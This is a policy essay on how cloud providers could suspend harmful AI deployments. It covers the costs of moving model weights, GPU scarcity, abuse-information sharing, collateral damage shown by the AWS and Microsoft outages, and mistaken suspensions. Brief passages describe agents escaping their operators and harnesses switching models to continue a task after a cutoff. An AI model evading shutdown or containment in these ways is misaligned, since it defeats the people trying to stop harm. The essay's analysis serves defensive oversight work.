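Besides weights and GPUs, the customer needs software that loads the model and answers requests. Free programs do this for most open-weight models on Nvidia chips, but moving to another manufacturer's chips can mean rewriting a lot of code. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, although Huawei's Ascend 910C chip outperforms the most popular of these cards in most respects. One reason the companies chose Nvidia is that they had already written much of their code for its programming platform.

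The customer also needs money, often in advance. A public chatbot depends heavily on its users being able to find it again, but a hacking agent doesn't have this problem because it has no users.

The time needed to copy the weights is rarely an obstacle. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second, so the copy takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Even at a tenth of that speed, it takes under five hours.

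Memory is a bigger problem, because the weights have to fit on the GPUs. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 2,000 gigabytes of weights need at least 25 of them. The table gives the same calculation for a smaller model and for newer chips. It also includes Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese developer Moonshot distributes in compressed form.

| Model | Size of weights | Time to copy at 10 gigabits a second | H100s (80 GB) | H200s (141 GB) | B300s (288 GB) |
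|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, two bytes each | 140 GB | 2 minutes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2,000 GB | 27 minutes | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, compressed | About 600 GB | 8 minutes | 8 | 5 | 3 |

These figures are minimums that cover only the weights. A model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling, and a 140-gigabyte model on one H200 would leave almost none for them. Providers usually install GPUs in servers of eight, so a customer that needs 25 H100s would probably rent 32. At $3 an hour each, 32 H100s cost about $69,000 a month, and two cost about $4,300.

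One server with eight B300s can hold the whole trillion-parameter model, so the size of a model's weights is no longer much of an obstacle to bringing it back online. The number of users is a bigger obstacle, because each server can handle only a limited number at once and a service with millions of users needs a great many servers.

### Which customers can move

A business that uses Claude through Bedrock has no weights to copy and needs no GPUs, so a hardware shortage would not stop it from moving. If AWS closes its account, the business can apply to another company that sells Claude, or adapt its software to a different model. Adapting the software might take hours for a simple chatbot and weeks for an agent built around one model's strengths. Another seller might refuse the business if it knew why AWS had closed the account. The developer could also withdraw the model from everyone, as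 Anthropic did with Fable 5.

A company that runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs can download the weights again if it loses its copy. If it has modified the model, it needs a backup of its own version. A 70-billion-parameter model with modest traffic needs only a couple of GPUs, and the company can look for them almost anywhere.

A large open-weight service is harder to move. Moonshot held talks about renting at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in Europe to serve its models, according to one of Tom's Hardware's sources. The talks came after the White House said that Moonshot had used such chips through a facility in Thailand. Another source described a proposal to charge Moonshot 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. A deal of that size would probably need a licence under the American export rule that took effect in November 2026. Moonshot's difficulty came from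 its nationality, not from a provider's complaint about harm, but it shows how few places can take a customer that needs thousands of chips.

A frontier developer spread over several clouds already has its weights and software in more than one place. Suppose it uses half of its computing power for inference, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, and loses a host that supplies 40% of the total. The remaining 60% could still cover the inference if the developer stopped most of its training. Some of the remaining chips might suit the work badly, and users would notice slower answers for a while. Even so, a host that suspended service to interrupt the current model might mainly delay the next one.

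If a frontier developer's main hosts all suspended it together, no other provider would have enough capacity to take it on. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had a little over 1.7 gigawatts of active power in late 2026, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). OpenAI's computing already drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. CoreWeave also had $132.5 billion of orders from customers expecting that capacity.

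A developer with its own data centres, such as Google or Meta, doesn't need to move. Other companies can refuse to sell its models or supply it with more chips, but its existing machines will keep running. Stopping them takes the developer's consent or a government order.

The shortage of hardware therefore hinders the largest services, including those that run open-weight models for millions of people, but does little to stop a small deployment. Proprietary models such as Claude are hard to restart elsewhere because only the developer and its chosen hosts have the weights.

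### Capacity and prices outside the large clouds

GPUs were scarce throughout 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found in the spring that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. GPUs for rent by the hour had sold out, and customers who had them were keeping them. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September.

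Prices kept rising, though estimates of how much vary. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites data from Silicon Data showing that the hourly price of an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. The price of the newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites another data company, Ornn, which put the increase by October at 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200. The two companies may be measuring different kinds of rental. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, for a total of 37.5%.

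New data centres did not quickly relieve the shortage. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS* reports that construction and power problems delayed some of Nebius's capacity until 2027. Another neocloud, IREN, also fell behind schedule.

Small orders seem to have been easier to fill by the autumn. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts most hourly prices for a single H100 between $2 and $7, with some machines at the large clouds costing about $12 per GPU. Akash, which published the article on its website, is a marketplace that rents out H100s, so it has a commercial interest. SemiAnalysis also warns that an advertised price doesn't prove a machine is available. Still, a customer can try dozens of sellers for two GPUs but very few for 2,000.

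An operator can also buy hardware and run the model without a cloud provider that could suspend it. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, cost $16,000 in August, up from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Two of these cards can hold a 70-billion-parameter model and cost about as much as renting two H100s for seven months.

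The GPU shortage should make neoclouds more willing to refuse or suspend suspicious customers, because they can soon rent the GPUs to someone else and lose little revenue. SemiAnalysis says that providers can now choose their clients and demand larger payments in advance. But a provider can also use its stronger position to charge suspicious customers more instead of turning them away.

Subletting weakens whatever checks the provider makes. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers dividing up their clusters and renting out the parts. These customers are in effect resellers, but may have no abuse department and no experience of vetting the people they rent to. A marketplace that lists machines from many owners also adds another company between the machine and its user.

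### How far providers warn one another

The large cloud providers can share warnings about AI through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives "potential threat actors" as an example of what they might share, so one member could presumably name a suspected abuser to another.

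They have used the channel against customers who break their terms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by collecting large numbers of the models' answers. Doing so protects their own business, but they may be less eager to exchange warnings about a fraudster who threatens only the public.

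The Forum also has gaps in how it covers customers who move to another provider. Its members do not include CoreWeave, Nebius or the GPU marketplaces. A Frontier Model Forum presentation defines threats as attempts to access or manipulate frontier models without authorisation, which would leave out a criminal running an open-weight model on rented GPUs. The presentation also treats incident response, which means containing an incident as it happens, as separate from information sharing. AWS, Microsoft and Google do not appear to keep a shared list of customers they have suspended.

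Competition law is one reason for caution. If AWS tells Microsoft that an account was used to attack a hospital, and Microsoft decides for itself whether to accept the customer, both companies can defend the exchange fairly easily. If they agree that neither will serve the customer, the agreement starts to look like a group boycott, which American and European law can punish. The risk is greatest when the customer competes with them, as an AI developer often does.

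The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts some exchanges of cyber-threat information from American antitrust law. But Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it for only a few months, so it is a poor basis for a permanent system. A warning about a chatbot that writes fraudulent emails also might not qualify for the exemption. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information.

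Privacy law also limits what providers can pass on. Under the EU's data-protection rules, a provider needs a legal basis for sharing a person's name or card details, and stricter conditions apply to information about crimes. Sending personal data to the United States is harder still. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's highest court struck down two successive agreements that allowed such transfers. They suggest that American providers could report to the government of the allied country where a customer is based, which could then share some of the information with the US government.

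Heim and colleagues also propose that providers use privacy-preserving methods to find customers who split training among several clouds. For example, two providers could compare scrambled versions of their customers' identifiers and learn only which ones match. The same method could reveal a suspended customer who opened an account elsewhere, if the customer used the same name, card or company number.

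### Sharing systems in other industries

Other industries have been exchanging reports of abuse for years. The table compares five systems.

| System | What members share | What the recipient does | Main weakness as a model for AI hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Decides for itself | Few members, and no known list of suspended customers |
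| Lantern, for online child safety | Usernames, email addresses and other signs of accounts that broke the rules | Investigates the account on its own service | Covers one kind of harm, on which nearly everyone agrees |
| Spamhaus, for email and malicious software | Internet addresses that send spam or host malware | Often blocks them automatically | An abuser can change address, and the next tenant inherits the block |
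| MATCH, for card payments | Businesses, and their owners, whose payment accounts a processor closed for certain causes | Checks the list before accepting a new business | An entry normally lasts five years, and an innocent business may struggle to remove it |
| Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, for American banks | Suspicions about money laundering or terrorist financing | Uses them in its own checks | Voluntary, and protects only registered institutions |

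MATCH is the closest equivalent to the shared list that cloud providers lack, because it lets the next company see that an earlier one ended the relationship, and why. Such a list can also do a lot of harm. A business that cannot take card payments may fail, and so may a software company that every major cloud refuses.

Lantern's approach is safer than an agreed ban because a warning from one company only prompts another to look at its own evidence. It also fits competition law better. A system for AI hosts could adopt this approach, make unconfirmed warnings expire quickly, and let customers challenge them. Providers would probably also need legal protection like Section 314(b), which shields American banks from lawsuits when they share suspicions properly.

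None of these systems would affect a host that stays outside them, perhaps in a country that hopes to attract business with lax rules. Heim and colleagues suggest giving countries access to advanced chips only if they adopt common oversight standards. They acknowledge that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners lead in chipmaking. Even then, chips already in other countries would keep running.

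### What one provider's suspension gains

A suspension by one provider interrupts the service, raises its running costs and often shrinks it. The value of a suspension depends on the size of the deployment.

Suppose a criminal service uses 64 GPUs. After a suspension, it finds eight the next day and the other 56 after three weeks. Without the suspension, it would have had 64 × 30 = 1,920 GPU-days over 30 days. Instead it has no GPUs on the first day, eight for the next 20 days and 64 for the last nine. That is 736 GPU-days in total, a reduction of 62%. If the service needs only two GPUs and restarts within half a day, the reduction is less than 2%.

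The second suspension may still be worthwhile, because a hospital under attack could use half a day to disconnect its systems and change its passwords. But the provider should not expect the effect to last, and higher prices won't prolong it much. If the rent on two H100s doubled from $4,300 to $8,600 a month, the operators of a profitable fraud could easily pay it.

Suspension may also cause investigators to lose track of a criminal who moves from a managed service to rented GPUs, but the criminal loses a proprietary model and may have to use a weaker one. Leaving an attack running in order to watch it would be hard to justify. For slower abuse such as fraud, the provider could preserve its records and speak to the police before closing the account. If the law allows, it could also warn the provider the customer seems likely to try next. For a small deployment, that warning may delay the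 restart more than the suspension itself.

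## Damage to other users and how it can be limited

A suspension that delays a criminal by only half a day can cut off innocent customers for as long or longer. Suppose a software company uses a hosted model to type up doctors' notes for 400 clinics, and someone at one clinic uses it to invent insurance claims. The cloud provider sees only the software company's account. If it suspends that account, the other 399 clinics lose the service too. Those clinics have no contract with the cloud provider and may not know which provider to call.

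A managed model service handles many customers' requests on the same hardware, so stopping a machine interrupts service for all those customers. Withdrawing a model breaks every program that relies on it and has no substitute ready. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects small businesses to be at greater risk, because large ones can afford to use a wider range of models.

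### Two large outages

Nobody appears to have measured how much damage a deliberate suspension of a major AI service does to bystanders. The best evidence comes from two accidents, one at AWS in October 2025 and one in November 2026 at Microsoft 365, an email and office software suite.

| | AWS | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 14.5 hours, on 19 and 20 October 2025 | 23 hours 50 minutes, on 12 and 13 November 2026 |
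| First failure | A database service lost its network addresses | A software bug overloaded the servers that connect users to the service |
| What failed | The database, new virtual machines, some sign-ins and call centres | Email and calendars, and parts of Copilot, Teams and other products |
| What kept working | Virtual machines that were already running | Most Teams messages and meetings |
| After the main recovery | Some data-analysis systems stayed down until early on 21 October | Users waited for a backlog of email |

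AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the first outage to an automatic program that updates the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. One copy of the program applied an old list of addresses. A second copy then deleted that list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

Engineers restored the addresses in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but full recovery took almost 12 more hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had to re-register so many of them that its attempts expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually got the system working by slowing new requests and restarting parts of it. The fault was in Virginia, but some customers in other regions could not sign in.

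During Amazon's 2025 cloud outage, users of over 2,500 companies submitted more than 11 million reports to Downdetector, a website that collects reports of outages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Cloud Outage Takes Down Many Online Services Around the World*. Reuters' *Factbox-Amazon cloud outage* (2025) called it the largest internet disruption since a CrowdStrike malfunction hit hospitals, banks and airports in 2024.

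ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna's explanation of how the failure spread. The bug had been in the software since July without causing trouble. In November, nearly 14% of the connecting servers' capacity was out of service for another reason, and Teams had just moved its traffic onto the same servers. When some servers stopped responding, their traffic went to the rest and overloaded those too. Within two hours, more than 80% had failed. The Irish Times' *Microsoft outage* (2026) adds that repaired servers failed again when traffic returned to them.

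The consequences depended largely on whether people had another way to do their work. Brazilian lawyers need codes sent by email to file documents, so the country's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for both days, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*. England's NHS Supply Chain had delays in orders and patient referrals, but its warehouses kept running and its staff could telephone customers. Cuthbertson's *All the major organisations affected by the Microsoft outage* reports that pharmacies had trouble contacting doctors' practices, and the NHS warned that some patients might struggle to get their medicines.

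The outage also disrupted AI services, although their models were still running. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported problems with the connectors that let their products use Microsoft 365, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026). Such problems can prevent an AI assistant from answering a company's email because it can't reach the mailbox.

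### How a suspension differs from an outage

A provider chooses the timing and extent of a suspension, while an outage affects whatever depends on the broken part. Suspending one AI model would leave email, storage and other models working, so it should usually do much less damage than a large outage. The difference would be smaller if a provider shut down a whole data centre or all of a large developer's machines.

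Suspensions can last longer than outages, however, because engineers try to end an outage as soon as they can, while a provider may keep a suspension in place until it is satisfied that the danger has passed. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, far longer than either outage. A hospital that can work with paper forms for a day may not be able to do so for three weeks.

Reversing a suspension is simple if the provider has only blocked an account's requests. If it has stopped thousands of machines, restoring them may be slow, as in the AWS outage, where recovery took much longer than fixing the original fault. A provider could instead take the milder step of preventing an account from starting new machines. AWS customers who couldn't start new machines during the outage kept the ones they already had, so this step wouldn't interrupt the account's current service, but it also wouldn't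 stop an attack already under way.

### Ways to limit the damage

On 12 November 2026, the day the Microsoft outage began, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). The paper warns that the broader a shutdown's effect, the more collateral damage it may cause, and contrasts disconnecting one chip with cutting power to an entire data centre. Before ordering a stop, officials should ask where the incident comes from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action, and how to check that it worked.

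Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET think that blocking internet addresses or access to the model could be enough against a criminal using a commercial service. They think an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may call for several broader measures together, and they do not rule out broad shutdowns. This seems right, because the least disruptive action is useful only if it stops the harm.

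**Acting on the smallest unit.** In the clinic example, the provider could ask the software company to block the one user without affecting the other clinics. This works if the company is honest and can find the user quickly. Otherwise the abuse continues while the provider waits. Cutting off a model may also fail to stop an agent that uses it. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the software around a model, called the harness, can switch to another company's model and continue the task. The provider therefore needs to find and stop the harness if it runs on the provider's machines, and warn other companies if it doesn't.

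During its recovery, AWS slowed background jobs so that requests needing an immediate answer could go first. A provider investigating an AI service could likewise slow part of it before suspending it, delaying overnight document processing while leaving a hospital's live assistant at full speed. However, the harmful requests may be among those that still go through.

Many Fable customers could switch to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. This keeps their services running, but the older model may have the same dangerous ability or make mistakes that the customer's software can't handle. Switching also requires spare machines. Suppose ten equal groups of servers each run at 70% of capacity. If three groups stop, the other seven must run at 100%. If a fourth stops, the remaining six would need 117%, and they may fail one after another, as Microsoft's servers did. A provider can reduce this risk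 by loading the older model onto the withdrawn model's machines before redirecting traffic.

**Exempting critical users.** Providers could keep a model available to hospitals and emergency services while they withdraw it from everyone else. Choosing which organisations to exempt is difficult, since a hospital may depend on a small supplier that isn't on any list of critical organisations. Exempt users would also remain exposed to the fault that prompted the withdrawal, and criminals would have more reason to steal their access keys. The exemption is safest if the provider restricts what the model may do, for instance by letting it summarise records but not change them.

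**Warning customers.** Advance notice lets customers prepare, but it also gives an abuser time to copy files or finish an attack. If the provider suspects a particular account, it should usually suspend that account first and tell other affected customers at the same time. It can give earlier notice when it withdraws a model that has not yet harmed anyone. The provider also needs a way to send warnings that will still work during a disruption. Microsoft's public status page briefly went offline during the November outage, according to Business Today's *Microsoft 365 disruption hits 74 countries; Outlook, Teams and Copilot knocked offline*.

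Restoring service in stages, a few customers at a time, lets engineers watch for the fault before it can affect everyone, though the first customers take more risk and the last wait longest. If the provider has misunderstood the cause, each stage may also bring back some of the harm.

Customers may want to restore their own services in stages. The council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed over the weekend after the Microsoft outage and reopened them one by one after checks. Eurasia Review argues that this caution will matter more with AI agents. In its hypothetical example, a hospital's purchasing agent loses its connection just after ordering supplies. The supplier has accepted the order, but the agent's records show it as unconfirmed, so the agent may order everything again when the connection returns. A customer can prevent this by having the agent prepare orders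 without placing them until an employee has compared the agent's records with the supplier's.

### Mistaken suspensions

A provider that acts quickly will sometimes suspend the wrong customer, who may then be unable to appeal through the usual support site. During AWS's 2025 outage, a faulty account-checking system stopped legitimate customers from opening or reading support requests for nearly three hours. AWS had designed its support site to ignore that system if it failed to respond, but the system returned wrong results instead. A suspended customer needs a way to appeal that doesn't depend on the locked account, such as a telephone number and a prearranged code.

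The provider's own staff usually do the first review. Google's target for most appeals is two business days. The consultant Alex Goryachev reports that OpenAI told Congress its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to check whether an alert about the company's own agents is genuine. OpenAI's staff know their own systems well, while a cloud provider may have to ask the customer what a program does. Even so, a provider could suspend first, have a second employee check the evidence within 30 minutes, and restore anything the evidence does not cover.

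Providers make clearer promises about outages than about mistaken suspensions. AWS commits to publishing a report after each outage that broadly and significantly affects customers, and to keeping the report available for at least five years. Microsoft aims to fix future outages within an hour, according to The Rio Times' *Microsoft Declares Code Red After Outage* (2026). Neither company appears to have made a similar commitment to customers it suspends by mistake.

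Customers who lose service because of a suspension usually get little compensation. Cloud contracts often give customers credit on their bills after an outage, but these credits typically exclude downtime from a suspension that the contract allows. Even a full refund may cover little of the damage. A company that sells software to clinics and pays $3,000 a month for a hosted model would get back about $100 for a lost day, even if it lost $20,000 in sales. The clinics would probably get nothing from the cloud provider.

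Making the provider pay for every loss would be fairer to the customer, but it would discourage justified suspensions as well as mistaken ones. It seems better to refund the suspended service automatically and require larger payments only if the provider had no reasonable evidence for the suspension or was slow to correct its mistake.

### European fears of an American cut-off

Some European businesses worry more about an order from the American government than about a provider's mistake. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that the removal of Fable in June 2026 cut off British users without warning. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

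ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear* reports a survey of 1,500 businesses in Britain, France and Germany by Proton, a Swiss company that competes with American firms in email and storage. Of the businesses surveyed, 74% were at least somewhat concerned about a "kill switch" cutting off their technology services, and 55% said they would have to shut down within a day of losing cloud and digital services. Two-thirds said they would change providers if they lost access, but only 44% had a documented, regularly tested continuity plan.

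Proton benefits from these fears, so its figures warrant some caution. Businesses may also overestimate how quickly they would have to close. The Microsoft outage lasted almost a day, and many affected organisations kept working with telephones and other tools, though they had lost only some of their services. The lack of tested plans is more worrying, because it would make any long suspension harder to survive.

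The large cloud companies have responded with legal promises and separate European services. Microsoft said in April 2025 that it would write its promise to fight suspension orders in court into its contracts with European governments. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to keep services running if a court forced it to stop. AWS opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. Staff in the EU operate it, and AWS designed it to keep working if it loses contact with the rest of the company. Google offers versions of its cloud that partners or customers can run themselves, including some with no connection to Google.

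Choosing a data centre in Europe does not provide the same protection. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, notes that a program running in Frankfurt may still call a model hosted elsewhere. If the model is proprietary, its developer can withdraw it from a European cloud as well as an American one.

These promises mainly concern government orders, so they should not stop a provider from using its own contract to suspend a customer who is attacking a hospital. But a provider could weaken them by presenting a political order as a safety decision. European customers would have more reason to trust a safety suspension if the provider gave its evidence to a European reviewer with the power to order the service restored.

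Microsoft could honor its promise to go to court without delaying a justified American order. It could isolate only the deployment that the evidence concerns, keep its other European services running, and challenge the order afterwards.

A European cloud service that can run without its American parent company may keep a harmful model running after the parent has tried to stop it. Its European operators therefore need their own emergency staff and the authority to suspend a customer.
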